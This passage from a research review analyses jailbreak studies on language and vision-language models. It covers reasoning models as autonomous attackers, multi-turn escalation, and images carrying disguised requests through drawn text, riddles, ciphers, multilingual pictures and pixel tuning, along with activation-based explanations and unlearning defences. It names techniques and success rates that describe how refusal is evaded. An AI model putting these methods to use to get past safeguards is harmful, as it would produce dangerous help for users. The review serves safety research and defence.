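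Skilled testers are expensive, but a reasoning model can do similar work. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The researchers gave them written instructions for jailbreaking other models and left them to plan and run the conversations. Each attacker tried to get answers to 70 harmful requests from nine target models in ten-turn conversations. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

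The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The results for individual targets are more informative, though each is still the best result from four attackers.

| Target model | Requests that received the top harm score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
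| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of them. The attackers mostly used ordinary persuasion, such as flattery and claims that the conversation was educational or hypothetical.

The researchers also tried DeepSeek-V3 as an attacker, since it is not a reasoning model. Only 4 of the 900 answers (0.4%) it drew from the targets received the top score. In the main experiment, the share ranged from 2.31% to 7.89%, depending on the type of request. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped, but it was not enough for Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its strategy to the target or became confused about its role. It got a top-scoring answer from at least one target for only 12.86% of requests. The attackers also appeared to need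 more instruction than a brief order to jailbreak the target.

In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, the researchers added a safety reminder to every message the targets received. Only 5 of 900 messages drew a top-scoring answer. Like Anil and colleagues with their warning text, the researchers did not measure how the reminder affected ordinary use.

### Extra tries or accumulated context?

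*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks comes from having more tries. In a ten-turn conversation, an attacker has ten chances to get a harmful answer and can learn from each refusal. Comparing that conversation with one direct request mixes the effect of the extra chances with the effect of the conversation itself. Hagendorff and colleagues' control experiment has this problem because it sent each request to each target only once. Li and colleagues' human testers had no fixed number of tries.

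Extra attempts alone can make a jailbreak much more likely to succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fits power laws to data on repeated jailbreak attempts against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell steadily as the number of attempts grew, except for Llama 3 8B. The many-shot curve is similar, but here the attempts were separate, so the model could not learn from earlier ones. A success rate that climbs smoothly over a series of attempts is therefore not evidence that the context is weakening the model's refusal.

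The objection doesn't apply to every result about context. Anil and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, and Yona and colleagues' 75% came from one prompt per request. Context can clearly weaken refusal without extra tries, but its contribution when a conversation escalates gradually is still disputed.

*MT-JailBench* comes closest to testing this. Zhang, Wei and colleagues first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 messages to the target. They then allowed at most ten messages, with no more than three retries at each turn and no restarts after a failure. The table gives the success rates on GPT-5.

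| Attack | Up to 50 messages, usual judge | Up to 10 messages, usual judge | Up to 10 messages, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |

Across GPT-5 and three other models, the tighter limits cut the success rates of Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker by 12 to 36 percentage points, so the objection is at least partly right for these three attacks. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, so it didn't depend on a large number of tries. But ten messages still give an attack more than one try, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues compared the multi-turn attacks only with each other, so Crescendo might have done just as well by sending ten separate requests.

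A fair test would use the same attacker, requests, target, judge and number of messages in two conditions. In one, the target would see the whole conversation. In the other, every message would start a new chat, but the attacker could still read the answers and reword the request. Rewording matters because some experiments, including Hagendorff and colleagues', set the models to give their most probable answer, so repeating a request would add little.

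Suppose one direct request succeeds 5% of the time, ten reworded requests in new chats succeed 40% of the time, and a ten-turn conversation succeeds 55% of the time. The conversation's success rate is 50 points higher than the single request's. Extra tries and rewording would account for 35 of those points, and the accumulated context for the other 15. Another test could put an unrelated conversation of the same length before the final request, to check whether the 15 points came from the content of the context or just its length.

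An automated attack called PAIR comes close to the new-chat condition, because one model repeatedly rewrites a request for a target model that never sees the earlier attempts. Li and colleagues' human testers outperformed PAIR and five other attacks, so extra tries probably don't explain the whole gap. But the testers may have been better at writing jailbreaks than the model running PAIR. Li and colleagues suggest restricting human testers to a single turn in future work, which would help separate the effect of skill from that of context.

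If most of the advantage comes from extra tries, developers could remove much of it by limiting how often a user can retry a refused request. If it comes from context, they would need to judge each new message together with the conversation before it.

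## How can an image carry a harmful request, and why might refusal learned from text miss it?

Personas and long conversations put extra text around a request, while an image gives the user a second channel. The harmful meaning may be in words drawn in the picture, in a scene that completes an innocent caption, in pieces that become harmful only when the model combines them, in a code that the model has to decode, or in pixel changes that people cannot see. Tuning the pixels usually requires access to a model's internals, but anyone who can upload a picture can try the other methods.

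### Pictures that anyone can upload

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested several older image attacks and some new ones on six models, using requests from HarmBench. An answer counted as a success only if at least two of three judge models rated it as clear, usable help. The table gives best-of-five success rates, except for the riddle attack, which counted as successful if any combination of the available riddles worked.

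| Model | Drawn words (FigStep) | Scene (MM-SafetyBench) | Pieces (picture riddles) | Code (picture cipher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 6.3% | 13.8% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 22.2% | 52.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 56.3% | 38.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 48.7% | 29.6% | 86.2% |

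Developers have released stronger models since, so these rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

FigStep (2023), the best-known attack that uses typographic images, rewords the request as well as putting it in a picture. In tests by Zou, Kang and colleagues (*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, 2025), it got past LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, on 62.4% of requests, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase. It now hardly works on GPT-5.2 but still succeeds on almost half of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5. Small differences between typographic attacks greatly affect how often they succeed. MM-SafetyBench, a 2024 test set covering 13 kinds of prohibited request, has its own typographic images, which succeeded on only 5.0% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5.

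MM-SafetyBench also contains scenes, which work like the photograph of the lemonade jug. A filter that reads only the typed message finds nothing wrong, but one that examines the picture might still recognise the jug. Azulay and colleagues removed that clue by replacing the harmful object with an everyday one and letting the surroundings suggest what it stood for, much as the umbrella came to mean a drink. This attack succeeded on 4.1% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5, but on 45.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had resisted the other kinds of picture fairly well.

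When a request is split into pieces, no single picture or sentence shows the whole harmful request. One picture riddle might lead the model to "lemon" and another to "drink", while the typed message asks how to make the result. A code hides the request more fully, because the picture contains only symbols that the model must translate. Gemini 3 Flash translated and answered nearly every coded request. As with the encoded text in Wei and colleagues' tests, weaker models may fail to answer only because they cannot work out the question. Azulay and colleagues found many such misunderstandings and warn that these attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting pictures.

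### Pictures of text in seven languages

A picture may also contain text in a language that safety training rarely covered. In June 2025, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested this combination in *Beyond Words*. They machine-translated harmful English requests into six other languages, then sent each request both as typed text and as a picture of plain black lettering on a white background. They repeated the test on three samples of 140 requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful or inappropriate. The table shows the average success rates for typed text and then for pictures.

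| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

The combined effect of language and picture format is clearest in GPT-4.1 mini, which gave harmful answers to 1% of typed Valencian requests and 5% of English requests shown as pictures. If the two effects were additive, the rate for Valencian pictures would be about 5%, but it was 32%. The model's refusal rate for Valencian fell from 83% when requests were typed to 51% when they were shown as pictures, so the new harmful answers mostly replaced refusals. Translation errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because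 the typed and picture versions contained the same errors.

Pictures did not always help the attacker. Llama 4 Scout gave fewer harmful answers to English requests in pictures than to typed ones. It also refused more of them, 84% compared with 74%, so it was not just failing to read them. Derner and Batistič also added a DAN-style system prompt to the pictures. With GPT-4.1 mini, this lowered the success rate in six of the seven languages, including from 32% to 21% in Valencian. The model may have treated the old persona as a sign that something was wrong.

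### Changes that people cannot see

A picture reaches the model as numbers, usually from 0 to 255 for the red, green and blue of each pixel. An attacker can change these numbers slightly, choosing each change to make a harmful answer more likely. Jain and colleagues describe this as an optimisation problem, which in simplified form is:

choose δ to maximise P(harmful answer | picture + δ, text), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

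Here δ is the list of changes, δᵢ is the change to one number, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. If ε is small enough, a person sees only the original picture.

To solve this efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient, which shows how a small change in each number affects the probability of the harmful answer. Computing it requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can estimate useful changes by sending many queries, or can tune the picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the target.

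Azulay and colleagues trace this route to several studies from 2024. Qi, Huang and colleagues found that a single tuned picture could make a model follow many harmful instructions. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh paired tuned pictures with benign text, combining this route with the use of harmless pieces. They needed access only to the vision encoder, which developers often take from a public model. Bailey, Ong and colleagues then generalised the approach under the name "image hijacks".

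It is uncertain how effective tuned pictures are against the leading closed models. Developers keep the weights private, so attackers have to tune a picture by querying the model, or tune it on another model and rely on the attack transferring. Azulay and colleagues did not include this kind of attack in their comparison, and success on an open model is weak evidence that the attack would work on a closed one.

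Sound and video offer similar routes. A recording can contain a spoken request, for instance, or small changes to the sound wave. Researchers have studied sound and video much less than still pictures. Of the 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 9 involved audio and 4 specifically targeted video.

### Safety examples are mostly text

Most vision-language models start from a language model already trained to refuse harmful text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, note that developers usually add little safety training with images, because harmful examples that combine pictures and text are harder to collect. If image jailbreaks work because of this lack of training, they are an example of mismatched generalisation.

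The rates for Czech, Slovenian and Valencian fit this explanation, because a picture of text in a less common language differs from the typical safety example in both format and language. The success of coded pictures on models that can decode them fits it too. But a shortage of image examples only explains why refusal might fail to carry over from text to images, not what goes wrong inside the model or why refusal often does carry over.

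### An image moves the model's activations

Several researchers have looked for the failure by comparing a model's activations with and without an image. The difference is called the activation shift:

m = x(picture and text) − x(text alone)

where x is the activation at the last token of the prompt. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the part of this shift that lies along the refusal direction as a measure of the picture's effect on safety.

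Zou and colleagues studied the shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They compared each picture with a written caption of it to keep the meaning roughly constant. When the input was all text, a simple detector trained on the models' activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 90% accuracy. A detector trained and tested on inputs with pictures was only about 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The text detector labelled about 70% of the harmful inputs with pictures as safe.

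The earlier graph-paper example shows how this might happen. Harmless requests averaged (1, 1), harmful ones averaged (4, 5), and the arrow between them was r = (0.6, 0.8). These averages have components of 1.4 and 6.4 along the arrow, so a boundary halfway between them is at 3.9. A typed harmful request at (4, 5) is well above the boundary. Suppose that presenting the same request with a picture moves it to (1, 3). Its component is then 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.0, which is on the harmless side.

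Zou and colleagues undid only the part of the shift that lies along the arrow. In the example, this means adding back 3.4r, which moves the request to (3.04, 5.72). Its component along the arrow is 6.4 again, but the rest of the picture's effect remains, so the model can still use the picture's content. This correction cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 8.5%.

A large enough push in any direction might stop the model answering simply by disrupting it. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, therefore compared removing the average image shift with removing a random direction of the same size. They began with requests that the model refused as text. With a jailbreak picture attached, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of 63 such requests. Removing the image shift at one layer raised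 the refusal rate to 61.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 15.9%. Across five models and three layers in each, removing the image shift worked clearly better than removing the random direction in 13 of 15 cases.

The shift therefore affects refusal, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers define a refusal. Yin and colleagues' main measure looked for stock phrases at the start of the answer. When a judge model classified the answers instead, the models had refused or deflected 81 to 95% of the requests with pictures even before the shift was removed. Removing it raised refusals by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 41 under the phrase test. Much of the apparent loss of refusal may have been a change in how the models declined.

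Yin and colleagues also found that harmless pictures and jailbreak pictures moved the activations in nearly the same direction. In the LLaVA test, the two average shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.95. Most of the shift seems to come from the presence of a picture rather than its content.

### A blank picture can make a model stricter or looser

If the presence of an image is enough to affect refusal, a blank one should affect it too. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed refusal in 17 settings: models refused less in 7, as Zou and colleagues' account predicts, but more in the other 10.

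The researchers used two measures to separate a model's general willingness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones:

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

separation = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A higher threshold means the model refuses less overall.

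A version of LLaVA-1.5-7B called Clean refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones when they were given as text. With the blank image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%. The image made the model less likely to refuse either kind of request, raising its refusal threshold from 0.25 to 1.10. The image barely changed how well the model told the two kinds apart, as its separation went from 1.11 to 1.12. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with the image, with refusals rising from 90.1% to 96.8% for harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% for harmless ones.

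Ordinary photographs had about the same effect as the blank image in most settings. The extra length usually did not explain the effect, because neutral text with as many tokens as the image did not reproduce it in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers could compare the two.

Images do not always make harmful requests look safe. D'Incà and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 4B, the activations for both safe and unsafe pictures lay towards refusal. The larger Gemma 3 12B fits that pattern, since the blank image raised its refusals of harmful requests from 76.9% to 92.5%. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activation for plain coloured pictures, safe and unsafe pictures became easier to tell apart. The activations already contained information about harm, but the general effect of having a picture had obscured it.

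### Does the image hide the harm or only prevent the refusal?

In most of Zhang, Feng and colleagues' settings, the image came after the request, so it could not change the model's activations on the request itself. Refusal still changed clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. The image must therefore have affected refusal at the end of the prompt or during the answer, which is also where role-play seemed to interfere with it.

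The researchers tested this by preventing everything after the image from drawing on it. MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9% of the harmful requests as text, 67.9% with the image, and 96.0% with the image present but blocked in this way. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they took the average change that the image made at the last token of the prompt and added it to text-only requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, compared with 81 when the image itself was included. The added change accounted for about half of the image's effect, and a random change of the same size had no clear effect.

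A blank image may not work the same way as a picture with harmful content. Zou and colleagues' detectors had trouble separating harmful from harmless inputs when the picture contained part of the request, which suggests the model did not fully recognize the harm. But in Azulay and colleagues' preliminary tests, a small Qwen model could still infer the meaning of a disguised object while its refusal signal was weak, so the picture had not hidden the harm. Both failures probably occur, and which one matters more may depend on how hard the picture is to interpret.

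### Does visual training erode earlier safety training?

Visual training may also damage what the model learned earlier, because it can change the same internal numbers that safety training adjusted. Zou and colleagues report that the 2024 study introducing the VLGuard safety dataset attributed the loss of safety to this forgetting and to harmful material in the visual training data. But they also cite two other 2024 studies that found the language model inside a vision-language model to be almost as safe as before visual training.

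Forgetting should weaken refusal of typed requests too. Suppose a language model refuses 95% of typed harmful requests before visual training and 90% afterwards, but only 60% when the same requests arrive as pictures. Forgetting could explain the 5-point drop in typed refusals, but the 30-point gap between text and pictures would need another explanation. Yin and colleagues used only requests that the model still refused as text, so their results suggest that such a gap is real, at least under their phrase test.

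But training does affect how a model reacts to images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released by the VLGuard researchers. Adding a blank image made the Clean version refuse far fewer harmful requests, but it raised the Mixed version's refusal rate from 87.2% to 95.4%. The two versions have the same architecture, so the difference presumably comes from their training.

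### Pixels allow very fine adjustments

Someone who edits a typed prompt has to replace whole tokens, and a reader can usually see the change. Pixels allow much smaller adjustments, and a picture contains a great many of them. An image of 896 by 896 pixels, the size that Gemma 3 uses, has 896 × 896 × 3 = 2,408,448 colour values. Suppose that changing one value by a single step moves some internal score by only 0.00001. If an attacker changes every value by two steps, each in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

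2 × 2,408,448 × 0.00001 ≈ 48

No single change is visible, but together the changes can have a large effect. Real networks do not respond so simply, so this is only an approximation.

This explains why tuned pictures can work, but typographic images and ordinary scenes need no tuning. Those images might work because the vectors a model receives from a picture can fall between the vectors for actual words, where safety training had no examples. Zou and colleagues cite a 2024 study that replaced picture vectors with those of actual words and found that models gave far fewer unsafe answers. But the replacement also discards visual detail, so the models may have answered less harmfully because they understood less of the picture.

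### Can safety training on text protect the image channel?

If missing image examples were the whole problem, training on text alone should not help much. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, found that it could help a great deal. They used unlearning, which trains a model not to produce certain material. Their method lowers this quantity:

−0.5 × loss(harmful answer) + loss(refusal) + change on harmless requests

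The minus sign means training raises the loss on harmful answers, which makes them less likely. The second part teaches the model to refuse instead, and the third keeps its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. The researchers changed only the language model inside two versions of LLaVA and used no pictures in training. The table shows how often a guard classifier labeled answers to two sets of image jailbreaks as unsafe. The last column gives the results of unlearning with FigStep's pictures instead of text.

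| Model and test | Before | After unlearning on text | After unlearning on FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% | 7.5% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, JailBreakV | 37.5% | 1.8% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | 54.9% | 2.1% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6, JailBreakV | 40.7% | 1.6% | 20.0% |

The text method took a little over two hours of training, compared with more than 14 for the picture version, and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. This does not show that text is better training material than pictures, because FigStep is a small set with a single style, and the text examples covered more kinds of harm. Ordinary safety training on a more varied set of image jailbreaks cut the rates to between 4.9% and 7.9%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harm covered matters more than whether the examples include pictures.

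Unlearning may carry over from text to pictures because both pass through the language model that writes the answer. It may also avoid the weakness of shallow safety alignment, because it lowers the probability of the harmful answer throughout its length. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a model starts to answer a harmful request about a picture, then declines partway through.

Refusal learned from text can also work on pictures without further training. D'Incà and colleagues steered three vision-language models with refusal directions taken from text. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, but at some layers it caused severe over-refusal. At one layer, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of safe pictures. After correcting for the general effect of images and limiting the strength of the steering, the researchers reported a 59.4% increase in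 Qwen3-VL's refusals on a video jailbreak test.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, three older models that connect vision to language in different ways. FigStep's success rate fell below 5% on all three. Unlearning from pictures protected less reliably against typed requests. LLaVA still gave unsafe answers to 13.9% of them, compared with 2.8% for InstructBLIP. Training only the vision encoder, or only the part that connects it to the language model, gave no protection against typed requests.

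Balaji and colleagues also tested the models that had unlearned from text on 90 typographic images in a wider range of styles. Between 57.7% and 69.2% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but a guard classifier judged only 16.3% to 39.4% of them unsafe. The first measure is too high because it counts broken or meaningless answers as successful attacks. The second is probably too low, because in a separate check against human judgements the classifier missed 74% of the unsafe answers that models gave after unlearning. The protection that looked almost complete on FigStep was therefore much weaker when the words were drawn in other styles.

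## Does a request succeed more often as an image than as words?

Most image jailbreaks disguise the request as well as moving it into a picture, so their high success rates do not show that models are more vulnerable to images than to text. The same disguise might work in words. If a model refuses a plain request for a lemonade recipe but answers one written in a code of picture symbols, either the picture or the code could be responsible. To tell which, a researcher would also have to test a code made of ordinary letters.

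### The same disguise in words and in pictures

Azulay and colleagues did this for the attacks they designed. For the text versions, they replaced the code's symbols with made-up words and the riddles' drawings with written descriptions. As a counterpart to the pictures with a disguised object, they wrote sentences in which an innocent word stood in for the harmful one, like the umbrella that came to mean a drink. They also compared these sentences with pictures of signs, book covers and similar objects on which they had replaced a harmful word. The table gives success rates for text and then for pictures, again best-of-five except for the riddles.

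| Model | Code | Disguised object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 8.2% | 16.9% → 11.5% | 16.9% → 14.4% | 24.5% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% → 14.5% | 19.0% → 45.6% | 19.0% → 48.6% | not tested → 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% → 40.9% | 8.1% → 4.1% | 8.1% → 12.9% | 39.6% → 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% → 97.5% | 58.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 32.8% | 67.9% → 52.2% |
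| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% → 87.4% | 39.0% → 41.1% | 39.0% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% → 86.2% | 29.5% → 35.6% | 29.5% → 51.5% | 51.6% → 29.6% |

Requests succeeded more often as images in 11 of the 23 comparisons and as text in the other 12. Some of the gaps are tiny. In the code tests, which used 159 requests, the difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro was a single request.

The gap on Claude Haiku 4.5 is much too large to be chance. It also appeared on a single try, where the text code succeeded 4.4% of the time and the picture code 15.1%. The size of the gap depended on the subject. For cybercrime, the best-of-five rate rose from 6.1% with the text code to 72.7% with the picture code, while for misinformation it was 33.3% with both. Disguised objects and riddles both worked less well on Haiku as pictures than as text, so it was not weak against pictures in general. On Gemini 3.1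 Pro, the picture code gave the attacker no advantage, but disguised objects succeeded more than twice as often in pictures as in sentences.

The image and text versions match most closely for the codes. They match least for the replaced words, because the text version is a set of sentences rather than a description of the sign or book cover. An appendix also describes a more lenient rule for the replaced-word pictures, which counts partial help as success, so their advantage over text may be overstated.

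### Fewer refusals, more misreadings

Putting a request in an image can make a model refuse less often without making it give more harmful help, because the model may misread the image. The table shows how the judges classified Claude Haiku 4.5's answers across all attempts.

| Input | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly helped | Fully helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
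| Code in pictures | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Riddle in text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 22.2% |
| Riddle in pictures | 25.8% | 67.8% | 1.0% | 5.4% |

Haiku refused both codes and riddles less often when they came as pictures. With the code, about half of the refusals disappeared, but in most of those cases Haiku misunderstood the request instead. With the riddles, misunderstandings also replaced a good deal of harmful help, so the success rate fell.

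Azulay and colleagues attribute the riddles' lower success mainly to misreading. We can roughly check this by leaving out answers in which the model misunderstood the riddle. Full help then makes up 35% of the remaining answers to text riddles (22.2 / 62.9) and 17% of those to picture riddles (5.4 / 32.2). Text riddles therefore get full help about twice as often as picture riddles, compared with about four times as often when all answers are counted. Misreading seems to explain much of the gap but not all of it, though this calculation ignores that a model can also refuse a riddle it hasn't solved.

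### Early evidence from inside Qwen models

Azulay and colleagues also measured how strongly different inputs activated the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B. Near the end of the prompt, activation was strongest for openly harmful text, moderate for openly harmful pictures, and much weaker for disguised requests, whether in pictures or in words. So the picture format may have weakened the activation somewhat, but disguising the request weakened it more.

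A separate test on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that the disguise did not hide the meaning. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations, to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there. They compared 20 pictures of dangerous objects with edited copies in which a harmless object replaced the dangerous one. Even for the edited copies, words for the dangerous object ranked high in the middle-to-late layers, and the harmless object's name recovered only in the last layer.

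The same method, applied to each patch of the picture, showed the harmless word most strongly over the new object and the dangerous words most strongly over parts of the surrounding scene. In the lemonade example, the model would detect an umbrella where the jug had been, but the lemons, sugar and ice around it would suggest a drink.

Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model works out the hidden meaning too late for it to trigger a refusal, much as Yona and colleagues proposed for innocent words in text. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence for the weak refusal signal and the evidence that the meaning survives come from models of different sizes, and the researchers did not edit any activations to test whether the timing causes the harmful answers.

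### 363 scenarios in both forms

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared text and images on a broader set of jailbreaks than the few unusual disguises Azulay and colleagues tested. The researchers work at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Its 26 experienced testers had written 363 harmful scenarios, each with a text version and an image version that used the same technique. Native speakers then translated all of them into Mexican Spanish.

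Nine people rated the English answers of four models and nine others rated the Spanish ones, giving 52,272 ratings. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. They used a five-point scale, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success for the attacker.

| Model | English, text | English, image | Spanish, text | Spanish, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
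| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Overall, the text versions succeeded 26.0% of the time and the image versions 24.4%. Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios and between raters, and found no credible overall effect of adding an image (the 95% interval included zero). The only large difference was on Pixtral Large, where text worked better. Success depended more on the scenario than on which model was tested.

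These results are weaker evidence about the effect of moving a request into a picture than the totals suggest. In 211 of the 363 image versions, the harmful words stayed in the typed message and the picture was harmless. Another 89 put words in the picture, and only 63 paired a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Most scenarios therefore compare harmful text alone with harmful text plus a harmless picture.

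The gap between text and image success rates can also change from one model to its successor. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested the previous generation of models on the same English scenarios. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30.1% of the text versions and 8.4% of the image versions, but GPT-5 had no such gap. Qwen VL Plus gave harmful answers more often to images (45.4%) than to text (31.9%), while its successor's rates were nearly equal.

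### Role-play and direct orders

The scenarios used six main techniques. Ford and colleagues compared them using odds ratios, with adding noise or distracting text as the baseline. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If adding noise succeeded 20% of the time, its odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A technique with an odds ratio of 3.14 would then have odds of 0.785, a success rate of 44%.

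Role-play in English had that odds ratio and was the most effective of the six. Telling the model to ignore its instructions was the least effective, with an odds ratio of 0.41, which would lower a 20% success rate to about 9%. Supplying the start of the answer, giving a persuasive reason, and forbidding the model to refuse fell in between, in descending order, and none of these three differed credibly from noise.

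This ranking fits the history of "Do Anything Now", in which explicit instructions to ignore the rules became less effective while ordinary role-play kept working. But the testers used different scenarios for different techniques, so role-play may have done well partly because they chose it for requests that models answer more readily.

### What changed in Spanish

The overall success rate was lower in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (27.8%). It fell from 50.5% to 32.0% for Pixtral Large and from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 31.2% to 35.6% for Qwen Omni, the most vulnerable of the four models in Spanish.

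Ford and colleagues mainly conclude that techniques that rely on language work less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful pictures work better. They report an odds ratio of 0.45 for the change in role-play and 1.58 for the change in harmful pictures. Both figures are relative to noise, whose effectiveness could also have changed. Role-play's odds were 3.2 times those of noise in English but 1.46 times in Spanish, and dividing 1.46 by 3.2 gives about 0.45. Role-play therefore lost most of its advantage over noise, and the Spanish figure is no longer credibly different from 1. But the ratio alone can't show whether role-play became less effective or noise became more effective.

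The figure for harmful pictures works the same way. In English, their odds of success were 1.38 times those of words drawn in a picture. In Spanish, they were 2.19 times, a ratio about 1.58 times as large. These ratios don't show that harmful pictures succeeded more often in Spanish than in English. Across all the image versions, the success rate was lower in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (26.7%). The apparent gain is also based on only 63 scenarios.

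The proposed explanation is that developers train refusal mostly on English feedback, which makes models sensitive to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. But a model that had learned to recognise role-play jailbreaks only in English should be easier to jailbreak with role-play in Spanish, not harder. Models might instead be less responsive to persuasion in Spanish, or the translated prompts might be less persuasive. Ford and colleagues reject the second possibility because less persuasive prompts would weaken every kind of attack equally, but that argument holds only if harmful pictures really did become more effective in Spanish.

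Other languages can have the opposite effect. In Derner and Batistič's tests, GPT-4.1 mini failed more often on pictures of Spanish text than of English text. Their pictures contained only the request, without any persuasive text, so losing rhetorical force in translation would have mattered less.

### Why two analyses of the same prompts disagree

In February 2026, the Appen team published an earlier analysis of the English answers. The team reported higher success rates for all four models and concluded that GPT and Claude models had become more vulnerable from one generation to the next. Ford and colleagues instead report that success rates fell in three of the four families and stayed level for Claude.

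The choice of raters seems to explain most of the conflict. The earlier analysis used twelve English raters, and Ford and colleagues kept nine of them to match the ages and genders of the Spanish panel. If both analyses used the same ratings, as their totals suggest, subtracting the nine raters' harmful ratings from the total shows roughly how the other three rated. For GPT-5, the twelve raters each rated 726 answers, and 2,318 of their 8,712 ratings counted as harmful. The nine gave about 1,185 of these, which leaves about 1,130 from the other three, or 52% of their 2,178 ratings. The last column of the table shows the result for each model.

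| Model family | Older model | Newer model, twelve raters | Newer model, nine raters | Newer model, three excluded raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19.2% | 26.6% | 18.1% | 52% |
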